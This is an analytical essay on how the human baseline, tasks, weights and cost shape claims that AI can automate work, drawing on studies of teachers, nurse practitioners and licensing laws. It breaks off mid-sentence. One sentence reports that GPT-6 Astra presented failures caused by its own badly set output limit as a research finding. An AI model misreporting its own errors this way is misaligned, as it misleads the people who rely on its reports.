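# Credentials, Measured Performance and Wage Weights as Baselines for AI Automation Thresholds

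## What an automation threshold compares

An automation threshold is a stated level of AI performance at which a task, a job or a share of the economy counts as automatable, or at which a policy takes effect. AI companies use these thresholds when they announce new models, and forecasters use them to predict job losses. Some developers also use them in safety policies to set the point at which stricter rules apply. Every threshold needs a baseline, which is a human standard to compare the AI system's work with. Three baselines recur in the debate: workers who hold some credential, the measured performance of people on the same task, and all paid work, with each part weighted by the wages it earns.

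In a typical claim, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) describes the model as the company's first that "performs at or above a human expert level". The phrase has a definite meaning only when five things are specified: the reference population (the group of people who supply the baseline), the quality required, the set of tasks, the weight of each task, and whether cost counts. OpenAI tied its claim to a test called GDPval, which specifies some of these, but readers have to work out the rest.

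Opposite verdicts on a model can both be true when a threshold doesn't specify the people, tasks and level of quality used for comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises professional outputs that "match industry standards". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested GPT-6.2 Astra and five other models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none of the six met the group's standard for its own employees. The two claims differ on all three points, so both can be true.

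### The formula

A system meets an automation threshold when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, p_i \;\ge\; S, \qquad p_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q_i^{AI} \ge q_i^{H} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks in the set, and $i$ indexes them. The weight $w_i$ is the importance of task $i$, and the weights add up to 1. The pass indicator $p_i$ is 1 if the system passes the task and 0 if it fails. It depends on $q_i^{AI}$, the quality of the AI's work on the task, and $q_i^{H}$, the human quality required. $S$ is the share of the weighted work that the system must pass, say 70%. If cost counts, a pass also requires $c_i^{AI} \le c_i^{H}$, meaning that acceptable work from the AI, including any checking and repair, must cost no more than acceptable work from a person.

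$q_i^{H}$ depends on both the reference population and the required quality. The quality of human work varies across the population, and a rule picks a point in that range, often a percentile. A bookkeeper at the 90th percentile does better work than 90% of bookkeepers. The median is the 50th percentile.

An invented bookkeeping job with four tasks shows how much these choices affect the result. Quality is scored from 0 to 100, and the threshold $S$ is 70%.

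| Task | Share of the job's pay | AI | Median bookkeeper | 90th-percentile bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 15% | 96 | 90 | 95 |
| Reconciling accounts | 20% | 88 | 82 | 93 |
| Drafting the monthly report | 15% | 85 | 78 | 90 |
| Settling disputes with suppliers | 50% | 55 | 75 | 88 |

With equal weights and the median bookkeeper as the standard, the AI passes three tasks out of four, or 75%, and the job counts as automatable. Weighting the tasks by pay lowers the score to 50%, and the job no longer counts as automatable. If the evaluator then drops supplier disputes because they happen by telephone and the test covers only computer work, the AI passes every remaining task and scores 100%.

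The same work by the AI can get different scores. With equal weights and all four tasks again, a 90th-percentile standard leaves one pass, or 25%. The evaluator could get the same result by using the median chartered accountant as the standard, if that accountant works about as well as a 90th-percentile bookkeeper. If checking the AI's reconciliations takes longer than doing them by hand, that task fails and 75% becomes 50%.

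### The people

*HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks (standard tests) for AI models that interpret images. Of these reports, 52 give no human baseline. Only one states a time limit for the people who took the test, so where a human score exists, readers can seldom tell whether those people were hurrying.

Calling a human baseline "expert" does little to specify who is being compared with the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires reports to state the number of human participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. For an "expert" baseline, a report must also state the field of expertise and the participants' education or relevant experience, because outsiders cannot interpret the comparison without knowing what kind of expert took part.

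Most descriptions of experts rely mainly on credentials. A credential is a formal sign of competence, such as a law degree or a record of ten years in a job. A licence is a credential that the law requires for certain work, such as practising medicine. Certification is voluntary, so a network technician may hold an equipment maker's certificate but can lawfully do the job without it. A job title is only the employer's name for a position, so "senior analyst" may mean two years' experience at one bank and ten at another.

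Proposals for the reference population vary widely. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) treats the whole world population as the ideal reference, but notes that this includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so an AI may reach "human level" more easily than it would against healthy, educated adults. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That group is sensible for general mental abilities but would be an odd choice for tax law, because most of the sample could not do the task at all.

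*TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing research experiments, is near the other end. Its 24 human participants all had research experience directly related to their tasks, and were paid to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, which is stricter than using the average. For example, if translators' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, about two thirds of the translators score between 60 and 80. The better of two independent attempts would then average 75.6, or 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five would average 81.6, or 1.16 standard deviations above it. The baseline therefore rises with the number of people the evaluator can afford to hire, even if their skill stays the same.

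### The quality

Measured performance is the quality, speed or outcome of a person's actual work, scored on the task itself, such as the share of a radiologist's readings that later tests confirm. Even when both the person's and the AI's work have been measured, the evaluator has to decide what counts as good enough.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 show the difference this makes. Expert graders compared work by the model's "Thinking" version with work by professionals, and the company reported the results in three ways: 70.9% wins or ties, 49.8% clear wins, and 61.0% when the scoring did not allow ties. The headline used the highest figure. Using the lowest would be just as misleading, because it suggests that the model fell narrowly short of the professionals, when the first two figures imply that it tied 21.1% of comparisons and lost only 29.1%. Two equally good workers who tied that often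 would each score about 60.6% on wins or ties. GPT-5.2 scored higher, so the figures support the claim that its work was better on average than those professionals' work on those tasks. They don't measure whether an employer would have accepted the work.

A separate standard is the minimum acceptable quality, which is the lowest quality that an employer or client would accept and pay for. It can be lower than the quality of the median worker's output, since employers and clients pay for plenty of mediocre work, or higher than that of most workers where errors are expensive. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used a standard of this kind in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They graded models on tasks from their own organisation, including graphic design and planning research projects, against the rubric they would apply to a colleague. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65%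 of the rubric items on average. Hong and her co-authors still counted that as failure, because the group would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

Their result is a good reason for the formula to use a pass indicator. A system can average 65% without passing a single task, so that score doesn't mean it is two thirds of the way to automation. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test. A supervisor can't accept part of an experiment like that. The pass indicator's drawback is that it measures only whether AI can replace a person, so it gives no credit for a flawed draft that saves someone half a day. It can also change abruptly. The group had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because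 Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group has partly automated that step in its daily work.

### The tasks, their weights and the cost

How close a model seems to automating work can depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 wins or ties 84.9% of the time on GDPval, whose tasks come from mostly digital occupations. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same model completes 6.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a standard that a paying client would accept. The two tests differ in their tasks, the people involved and the quality standard, so the gap between the scores cannot be attributed to any one of these.

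No choice of tasks is neutral. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reject building a test around each industry's share of national output. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can put the strongest models to profitable use, so their benchmark covers areas such as chip design and quantitative trading and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on it. The design is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models, but the score would be a very poor estimate of how much work AI can do, because Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that leading models mostly fail.

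The choice of weights affects the score even when the task list is fixed. When the Remote Labor Index first came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, counting each project equally. Scale AI, a data company that helped build the index, also reported that the agent's completed projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%. Weighting by price roughly halves the score because the completed projects were cheaper than average.

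Weights for the economy as a whole usually come from the wage bill, which is the total pay for an occupation or task. A thousand bookkeepers who each earn 50,000 dollars a year have a wage bill of 50 million dollars. Dividing that by the wage bill of all the work under study gives the occupation's wage weight. Some well-known definitions include no weights. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), for example, defines artificial general intelligence by comparison with "most human experts" at "most intellectual tasks" on a computer, without specifying whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours spent on them or the pay.

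OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.2 produced its GDPval outputs for less than 1% of what the professionals cost. That estimate doesn't include paying somebody to check the outputs, which an employer must also do. A half-hour check on a task that takes a professional seven hours uses about 7% of that time. For cheap models, the cost condition therefore depends mostly on how much human checking the work needs.

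### Three baselines and the question between them

Credentials and measured performance are alternative ways to set $q_i^{H}$, the quality the work must reach. Wage weighting supplies $w_i$, which determines which tasks count and by how much, but does not determine whether a system has passed any of them. An evaluator can therefore combine it with either of the others, for example by requiring the quality of the median licensed accountant and weighting each accounting task by pay. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) partly does this, taking its human work from professionals with at least four years' experience and using total wages to choose the occupations.

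The choice is between credentials and measured performance, and credentials are harder to use because $q_i^{H}$ describes a piece of work rather than the person who holds the licence. Turning "as good as a licensed accountant" into a number requires either scoring the work of licensed accountants or assuming that the licence guarantees a certain level of performance. That assumption is a prediction, and researchers measure the strength of such predictions with a validity coefficient, which is the correlation (from -1 to 1) between a predictor and later job performance. For example, a coefficient of 0.3 between years of experience and supervisors' ratings would mean that experience accounts for 9% of the variation in the ratings (0.3 squared).

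How far a credential can stand in for measurement is an empirical matter. It depends on the gap between credential groups compared with the within-group spread, which is how much performance varies among people who hold the same credential. The usual way to express this is

$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}$$

where $m_1$ is the average performance of people with the credential, $m_0$ the average of people without it, and $s$ the standard deviation inside each group, taken here to be equal.

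If $d$ is 0.2 and performance follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen licensed worker outperforms a randomly chosen unlicensed one only 56% of the time, and 42% of unlicensed workers do better than the median licensed worker. If $d$ is 2, those figures are 92% and 2%. When the two groups are the same size, these values of $d$ correspond to validity coefficients of about 0.10 and 0.71.

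If the evidence fits the first case, "as good as a licensed worker" could describe almost any level of work in the occupation, and a threshold would have to specify a percentile of measured performance to be testable. If it fits the second, the licence provides most of the information about performance and saves the expense of scoring people's work. Averages can also hide a licence's effect at the bottom of the range. A rule that kept out only the worst 2% of practitioners would raise the average by about 0.05 standard deviations, too little for most studies to detect, though in surgery those may be the people the rule is meant to exclude.

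## Teachers and emergency clinicians: differences within and between credential groups

Researchers need a score for each worker to compare the gap between credential groups with the spread within them, but such scores are available in few occupations. Several people usually contribute to a piece of professional work, and a supervisor's rating depends partly on who the supervisor is. Schoolteachers and emergency clinicians are exceptions because a primary-school class usually has one mathematics teacher for the year, and one clinician usually takes charge of each patient in an emergency department. Some school districts and hospitals also give the same work to people with very different training, so researchers can check how well training predicts performance.

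### Teachers in New York City

New York State requires public-school teachers to hold a certificate, which despite its name is a licence. Candidates traditionally earn it by studying full time for a year or two in an approved education programme. Around 2000, New York City could not find enough teachers who had done this. Of the more than 50,000 teachers it hired between the 1999–2000 and 2004–2005 school years, 46% had the regular certificate, 34% had none and 20% had an alternative certificate, which let them teach while taking evening courses. Most of the alternative group came through the city's Teaching Fellows programme, which prepared them in a seven-week summer course. Fewer came from Teach for America, a non-profit that places graduates in schools for two years. The city also recruited teachers with foreign certificates.

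Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008), in *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, compared the test scores of these teachers' pupils in grades four to eight, roughly ages 9 to 14. Their mathematics data cover 18,856 teachers and 623,482 pupils. The regularly certified teachers tended to work in schools with better-prepared children, so comparing raw averages would be little use. Value-added estimation is meant to remove that advantage. A teacher's effect is estimated as the difference between pupils' actual scores and the scores predicted from their earlier results and circumstances.

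The first step is to put all the scores on one scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each grade and year. On that scale, a gain of 0.10 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The second step is a regression, which finds the best prediction of each pupil's score from the other information:

$$A_{it} = \beta X_{it} + \gamma \bar{X}^{c}_{it} + \zeta \bar{X}^{s}_{it} + \delta W_{it} + \pi_{gt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

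$A_{it}$ is the score of pupil $i$ in year $t$. $X_{it}$ contains the pupil's characteristics, including the previous year's scores, absences, suspensions and eligibility for free school lunches. $\bar{X}^{c}_{it}$ and $\bar{X}^{s}_{it}$ are the averages of those characteristics in the pupil's class and school, and $\pi_{gt}$ adjusts for the grade and year. $W_{it}$ gives the teacher's certification group and years of experience, so $\delta$ includes the gaps between groups. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of the score that the regression does not predict.

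These are the gaps in mathematics, in standard deviations of pupils' scores, between each group and regularly certified teachers with the same experience:

| Teacher's group when hired | Before adjusting for pupils | After adjusting for pupils, classes and schools |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching Fellows | −0.20 | +0.01 |
| Teach for America | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Recruited from abroad | −0.48 | −0.03 |
| No certificate | −0.13 | 0.00 |

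Nearly all of the apparent advantage of certified teachers reflected differences in the students they taught. The adjusted gaps hardly changed when Kane and colleagues compared only teachers in the same school, grade and year. The only statistically significant gap in reading was 0.01, in favour of certified teachers over Teaching Fellows.

The spread within each group takes a further step. Kane and colleagues averaged the unpredicted part of the scores over each classroom. That average mixes the teacher's lasting effect with luck, such as a disruptive pupil or a barking dog on the day of the test. For teacher $j$ and classroom $c$,

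$$r_{jc} = \mu_j + \xi_{jc}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the lasting effect and $\xi_{jc}$ is the luck. If luck in one classroom has nothing to do with luck in the next, then only $\mu_j$ can make two classrooms of the same teacher resemble each other, and the covariance between them equals the variance of $\mu_j$. In primary-school mathematics the classroom averages had a standard deviation of 0.21, and the lasting effects had one of 0.13. Among new teachers the figure was 0.12 whether they had regular certificates, no certificates or places on the Teaching Fellows programme.

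The often-quoted figure of 0.33 comes from the standard deviation of 0.13. In a bell curve, the average of the top quarter is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average of the bottom quarter, and 2.5 times 0.13 is about 0.33. Kane and colleagues describe this as almost ten times any difference between certification groups. That ratio somewhat overstates the contrast, because it compares the gap between the top and bottom quarters with the gap between the averages of whole groups. One standard deviation, 0.13, is a fairer measure, and it is still about five times the largest adjusted gap in the table.

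In primary schools, the widest gap was 0.015, in favour of Teach for America. Dividing by 0.13 gives a $d$ of about 0.12, so a randomly chosen Teach for America teacher would outperform a randomly chosen certified one about 53% of the time. In middle schools, the lasting effects had a standard deviation of only 0.08, and teachers recruited from abroad scored 0.034 below certified ones. That gives a $d$ of about 0.4, so the certified teacher would outperform the recruit in about 62% of random pairs. The recruits held certificates from their home countries, so this gap compares two routes into the job and doesn't measure the benefit of certification itself. The gap between middle-school teachers with the regular certificate and those with none was 0.001.

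This doesn't prove that the certificate is worthless, for two reasons. Pupils of first-year uncertified teachers scored 0.017 lower in mathematics than pupils of certified beginners, and the gap disappeared among teachers with two years of experience, either because the uncertified teachers learned on the job or because the weaker ones left. The city had also selected every teacher in the data, so the results can't show how well people would teach if it had hired anyone who applied, which is closer to the question that licensing laws raise.

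Measured performance has its own weakness, which is that one year of it is noisy. Kane and colleagues therefore shrank each teacher's average towards zero, multiplying it by the share of its variance that comes from lasting differences:

$$\hat{\mu}_j = \bar{r}_j \cdot \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_\xi^2 / n}$$

where $n$ is the number of classrooms. With the primary-school figures, the multiplier is about 0.38 for one classroom and 0.55 for two. A teacher whose first class finishes 0.20 above its prediction therefore gets an estimate of only 0.08, and one who repeats the result gets 0.11. An evaluator who replaced "certified teacher" with a measured baseline would need several classes per teacher, or a large group of teachers, before the baseline settled down.

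### Whether value-added measures the teacher

The main objection is that schools don't assign pupils at random. A head teacher may give the children of pushy parents to a favourite colleague, and those children may improve for reasons that last year's scores don't capture. The regression would then attribute the parents' effect to the teacher, and some of the 0.13 would not be due to teachers.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, defend a test of whether value-added reflects the teacher or the students she is assigned. The test relies on teachers changing jobs. Suppose a school has four fourth-grade classes, and an average teacher replaces one with a value-added of 0.20. The mean value-added of the fourth-grade staff falls by 0.05. If the estimate is right, the next year's fourth-graders should score 0.05 lower on average. If her estimate was high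 only because she was given promising children, the school still has such children in other teachers' classes, and the grade's average should not change. The test estimates each teacher's value-added from other years, so that the same luck does not affect both the estimate and the scores it is compared with.

In New York the scores moved by about 96% of the predicted amount. Jesse Rothstein, a long-standing critic of value-added measures, reproduced the result with data from North Carolina, and Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger reproduced it in Los Angeles. Rothstein still doubted the method, partly because the test drops teachers who have no data from other years, who made up about 16% of the teacher observations in New York. A more troubling objection was that changes in staff also predicted changes in the scores pupils had earned the year before, which the new teachers could not have caused.

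Chetty and colleagues reply that those earlier scores had themselves gone into some teachers' value-added estimates, so a correlation would appear even if the test were sound. When they excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the coefficient on earlier scores fell from 0.171 to 0.052, which they could no longer distinguish from zero, and the main result did not change significantly. That is a convincing answer to the second complaint, though it comes from one party to the argument. (Chetty and Rothstein were also expert witnesses on opposite sides of *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit over teachers' job protections.)

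The dispute makes little difference to the comparison with certificates. Rothstein's corrections lower the causal share of differences in value-added to 93.3% or, with his treatment of missing data, 86.0%. Applying the 86.0% figure would reduce the 0.33 gap among New York teachers to about 0.28, which is still far larger than any gap between certification groups.

The tests show that teachers with high estimates are, as a group, about as good as predicted. They don't establish that any particular teacher's estimate is right, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out, and Chetty and colleagues concede that their design can't measure these errors. This limitation is tolerable when the baseline is the average of a few hundred highly rated teachers, but it is a real problem when an evaluator hires only three of them to compare with an AI tutor.

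### Nurse practitioners and physicians

New York teachers with different certificates differed by a year or two of preparation. In the working paper *The Productivity of Professions* (2022, revised December 2025), Chan and Chen studied a much wider gap, between physicians and nurse practitioners. American physicians spend four years in medical school after university and then three to seven years in supervised hospital training. Nurse practitioners are nurses with a graduate degree, usually taking one to four years, that qualifies them to do some of the work of physicians. They are not required to complete a hospital residency, and they earn about half as much as physicians.

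In December 2016, the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) allowed nurse practitioners to treat patients without a physician's supervision. Chan and Chen examined 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VHA emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020. The patients saw one of 156 nurse practitioners or 1,348 physicians.

The nurse practitioners were given easier cases than the physicians, which biases a simple comparison in their favour. Their patients were younger, had fewer chronic illnesses and had spent less time in hospital the year before. Before any adjustment, the nurse practitioners look better on every measure. Their patients stayed 120 minutes on average, against 175 for the physicians' patients, and cost $813, against $978. Only 0.75% of them had a preventable hospitalisation (one that good earlier care should have avoided) within 30 days, against 1.39% of the physicians'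 patients. Adjusting for everything in the records, including blood pressure and diagnosis, shrinks the nurse practitioners' apparent cost advantage from 30% to 10%. The remaining gap may still reflect easier cases, because the staff who allocate patients can see things that the records omit, such as how ill somebody looks.

Chan and Chen addressed this with an instrument, a variable that affects who treats a patient but is otherwise unrelated to the patient's outcome. They used the number of nurse practitioners on duty that day. Departments set their rosters months ahead, without knowing which patients will arrive. Chan and Chen therefore compared patients who arrived at the same department in the same year and month, on the same day of the week and at the same hour, but when different numbers of nurse practitioners were on duty.

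One more nurse practitioner on duty raises a patient's chance of seeing one by 18.6 percentage points. It also raises the average length of stay across all patients in the department by about 2%. If the roster affects patients only by changing who treats them, that 2% must come from the 18.6% of patients who switched clinician. Dividing 0.020 by 0.186 gives an effect of about 11% for each of them. The same calculation gives 7% for cost.

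The sign reverses among patients who saw a nurse practitioner because of the roster. They stayed 11% longer (about 18 minutes) and cost 7% more (about $66). Their rate of preventable hospitalisation was 0.25 percentage points higher, an increase equal to 20% of the average rate. Chan and Chen found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days, but the confidence interval is too wide to show that the two professions are equally safe. It runs from 0.34 percentage points lower to 0.11 points higher for nurse practitioners' patients. The average death rate was 1.25%.

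The argument depends on that "only," and Chan and Chen tested it in several ways. Patients' ages, illnesses and predicted risk of death were the same however many nurse practitioners were working, and so was the quality of the physicians on duty. Nurse practitioners might have slowed their colleagues down by asking for help, so Chan and Chen also looked at patients who arrived between 5 and 8 in the morning and saw a physician before the nurse practitioners' shifts usually began. Those patients did no worse on days when nurse practitioners came on duty afterward. The estimates apply only to patients whose clinician depended on the roster, and these patients were healthier than the average emergency patient.

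### The spread among individual clinicians

Physicians do better on average. To find out how often an individual nurse practitioner does better than an individual physician, Chan and Chen estimated each clinician's effect on the total cost of a visit. They added up the costs of emergency care, any hospital admission and any preventable hospitalisation in the next 30 days, valuing each hospital stay at $19,220. They again used the roster as the instrument, this time based on which individual clinicians were on duty.

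As with the teachers, luck inflates the measured differences between individuals. Chan and Chen therefore split each clinician's patients at random into two halves, estimated the clinician's effect in each, and kept only the variation that the halves shared. A physician one standard deviation costlier than the average physician raised the cost of a visit by 21%, and the equivalent figure for nurse practitioners was 22%. The gap between the professions on the same measure was 6.7%. Physicians at the 25th and 75th percentiles of productivity differed by about $870,000 a year in medical spending, roughly three times the average difference between a nurse practitioner and a physician.

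Put together, these distributions imply that in 38% of random pairs the nurse practitioner is the less costly of the two. An illustration shows how small a gap that is. If both professions followed bell curves with the same spread, the chance that the nurse practitioner does better would be

$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Setting $P$ to 0.38 gives a $d$ of about 0.43, so the average physician would be 0.43 within-profession standard deviations better than the average nurse practitioner. About a third of nurse practitioners would do better than the median physician. With groups of equal size, the validity coefficient of the physician's licence would be about 0.21, which accounts for some 4% of the variation in productivity. None of this is an estimate from the study. Chan and Chen did not assume bell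 curves, and their own average gap and spreads give a $d$ nearer 0.31, which under bell curves would put the nurse practitioner ahead in 41% of pairs.

The 38% also depends on using spending as the measure of performance, which captures harm to the patient only when the harm leads to a hospital stay. A clinician who sent home a patient who then died would have low recorded spending. Even if the true gap between the professions were twice the estimate, the nurse practitioner would still do better in 28% of pairs.

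Pay tracks profession much more closely than productivity. In randomly chosen pairs of one physician and one nurse practitioner, the physician is better paid 99% of the time but more productive only 62% of the time. Within each profession, pay and productivity are almost unrelated, even though physicians' pay differs by about $117,000 a year between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Among nurse practitioners, those whose care cost more were, if anything, paid slightly more. This is a problem for thresholds that use wages to measure the value of work. Departments also made little use of individual skill when assigning patients. They tended to send harder cases to physicians, but not to the better physicians in particular.

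### Objections, and the cases where the licence matters

*Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* (Brooks, 2023) collects the nursing profession's responses to the first version of Chan and Chen's working paper. The president of the American Academy of Emergency Nurse Practitioners said that the unadjusted data did not support the paper's conclusions. That is true, but the unadjusted data are distorted because nurse practitioners are given easier patients. He and others also complained that the paper had not been peer reviewed, that it drew on one kind of workplace, and that 156 nurse practitioners cannot represent the whole profession. The first complaint no longer applies, since the *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2026. The complaint about numbers is weaker now, because a wider sample of 110 departments and 491 nurse practitioners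 gave similar results. The complaint about the workplace is still fair, because emergency departments see sicker people than family doctors do, and the departments studied all belong to a single health system whose patients are 91% male.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the study compares people trained for emergency care with nurse practitioners mostly trained for family medicine, because the VHA does not require its emergency nurse practitioners to hold a certificate in emergency care. But the institute's own figures suggest that this mismatch is normal. About 0.9% of nurse practitioners held the emergency certificate in 2020, and 78% of those working in emergency care had the family one. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to the nurse practitioners whom emergency departments employ, though it gives little indication of how well specially trained ones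 would do.

Physicians' organisations have overreached in the other direction. O'Reilly's *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, an article for the American Medical Association (AMA), presents a $129 million increase in the VHA's medical spending as something nurse practitioners caused. The figure is a projection of the yearly cost, after savings on wages, of giving nurse practitioners a quarter of the VHA's emergency visits instead of none. Before the wage savings, the projected cost is $197 million, with a confidence interval from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million. If departments gave nurse practitioners the simplest quarter of cases, the net cost would drop to $29 million.

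That last figure suggests where a physician's licence is most informative. Chan and Chen sorted visits into quarters by the number of other illnesses the patient had. The table gives the effect of seeing a nurse practitioner for each quarter, and asterisks mark estimates that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

| Patient's other illnesses | Length of stay | Cost of emergency care | Preventable hospitalisation (percentage points) |
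|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest | +4% | +3% | +0.56* |
| Second quarter | +6% | +7%* | +0.44* |
| Third quarter | +12%* | +8%* | +0.25 |
| Most | +28%* | +12%* | −0.51 |

The difference in time and money between nurse practitioners and physicians was too small to tell from zero for the simplest patients, but substantial for the most complicated quarter. For patients with the deadliest 5% of diagnoses, nurse practitioners' care cost about 25% more, and their hospital admission rate was 26 percentage points higher. A physician's licence therefore predicts a good deal about how many resources a clinician will use on these patients.

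The last column shows the opposite pattern, which summaries of the study tend to leave out. Nurse practitioners' simpler patients had more preventable hospitalisations, while their patients with the deadliest diagnoses had fewer, by about 3 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that clinicians who are unsure about a very sick patient act cautiously. They keep the patient longer, order more tests and admit them, which costs money but catches problems. They may send home someone who seems fairly well, even when they are equally unsure.

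The study can't separate the effects of medical training from those of selective admission. At the universities that Chan and Chen checked, medical schools accepted 3% to 7% of applicants and graduate nursing programmes 25% to 63%. Some evidence suggests that practice matters. The gap in length of stay was about half as large among clinicians with one standard deviation more experience of the patient's condition (roughly 108 extra cases), but the gap in preventable hospitalisations did not shrink.

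Smith quotes Chan in an AMA interview, *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, as calling professional title informative but "a coarse signal of productivity". How informative the title is for setting an automation threshold depends on the patients and the outcome measured. If an evaluator tests an AI system on complicated cases and scores it on cost, using physicians rather than nurse practitioners as the baseline would set a distinctly higher bar. For simple cases scored the same way, the choice would hardly matter, unless the evaluator also counted patients hospitalized a few weeks later.

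## What licensing rules and licensing examinations guarantee

The studies of teachers and clinicians covered only people employers had hired, so they can't show whom a licence keeps out. A licence may rank workers badly and still protect the public by excluding the few who would do serious harm.

A licensing exam that ranks candidates poorly can still exclude many of the worst, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that exam scores have a validity coefficient of 0.3 and that the lowest-scoring fifth of candidates fail. If scores and performance follow bell curves, the people who pass perform only about 0.1 standard deviations better on average than all the candidates, and the spread among them is 98% as wide. Knowing that somebody passed therefore helps little in estimating how well they perform. But a candidate at the 2nd percentile of performance has a 41% chance of failing,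 compared with 19% for the median candidate. The exam also fails many people who would have performed adequately.

If a licence sets only a minimum standard, an AI system could be "as good as a licensed worker" by matching the worst person the law allows to practise, though few people use the phrase to mean that.

### Home repairs, midwives and teachers

Licensing laws affect nearly 30% of American workers, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses*. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studies a market where customers can also read reviews, an online platform for home improvement services. Its data cover more than a million requests that customers posted in 2015, according to the builders' magazine JLC.

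The platform verifies professionals' licences before displaying them. Farronato and colleagues used variation in the date of display to isolate the effect of showing customers a licence, and found that it influenced their choices little compared with ratings and prices. Customers might be wrong to ignore licences, so the researchers also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser rules. Stricter rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better customer ratings or a greater likelihood that customers would use the platform again.

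This is decent evidence against strict rules for painting a fence, but weaker evidence against them for electrical work. Customers can't see whether the wiring behind the plaster is safe, and their reviews won't reflect a fault that starts a fire years later. States may also have chosen strict rules for reasons related to prices or quality.

In the early twentieth century, many American women gave birth at home with a midwife, and many midwives had little formal training. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) estimates the effects of midwife licensing by using differences in when states and cities introduced it between 1900 and 1940. Requiring a licence cut maternal mortality by 7% to 8% and may have modestly reduced infant deaths. The effect on midwives' own patients was probably larger. If midwives attended half of all births, the risk was the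 same in the other half, and the law changed nothing there, deaths among midwives' patients must have fallen by about 15%. The laws introduced training as well as exams, so some of the gain may have come from what midwives learned rather than from who was kept out.

Kiser found little evidence that licensing affected mothers' or infants' health in more recent data, from 1989 to 2021, when some states began to license midwives who are not nurses. There was much less danger for a licence to remove than when the earlier laws were passed. The new licences also gave women an extra legal option, whereas the earlier laws had restricted one. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, most noticeably among college-educated mothers, low-risk pregnancies and women who paid for the birth themselves.

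*The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (Larsen, Ju and colleagues, 2020) examines the whole range of teacher quality, whereas most research on licensing looks only at the average. It covers 37 kinds of requirement for teachers in every state and Washington, D.C., from 1991 to 2007. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, its measure of a teacher's quality was based on average scores on the SAT, a college admission test. Stricter rules, especially those that demanded more academic courses, raised the bottom of the range among secondary-school teachers. The paper found no significant loss of quality in districts with many poor or minority pupils, where one might expect strict rules to cause shortages.

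Larsen and colleagues measured how selective teachers' colleges were, which is another credential, and did not measure the quality of lessons or pupils' progress. The law's apparent success as a minimum standard is therefore uncertain, because demanding more academic courses may favour graduates of selective colleges whether or not they teach better. In New York, certified and uncertified teachers had prepared very differently, but their pupils learned about the same amount.

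These results are compatible if a licence contributes only what other checks miss. Let $b$ be the share of would-be workers who would do serious harm, $s$ the share of those whom employers or customers would reject anyway, and $l$ the share of the remainder whom the licence stops. Then

$$\text{share of would-be workers removed by the licence} = b\,(1-s)\,l$$

A licence removes fewer dangerous applicants when other checks already catch some of them. Suppose 10% of applicants are dangerous and the licence stops half of those that other checks miss. With no other checks, it removes 5 in every 100 applicants. If employers already reject 80% of the dangerous ones, it removes 1 in 100. A woman choosing a midwife in 1910 had little to go on except her neighbours' opinions, and deaths were rare enough that a careless midwife could keep her good reputation for years. A homeowner in 2015 could read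 a page of reviews, and a school district can interview applicants and check their references.

### What exam scores predict

A licence usually records only that somebody passed an exam. The score contains more information, and the best evidence that it predicts anything about later work comes from American hospitals. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Bradley Gray and colleagues examined 6,898 hospitalists, physicians who specialise in treating hospital patients, who had finished training between 2016 and 2018. They compared the physicians' scores on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam with the outcomes of patients insured by Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. ABIM certification is voluntary and separate from the state licence. The researchers adjusted for the hospital, patient characteristics and the physician's years of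 experience.

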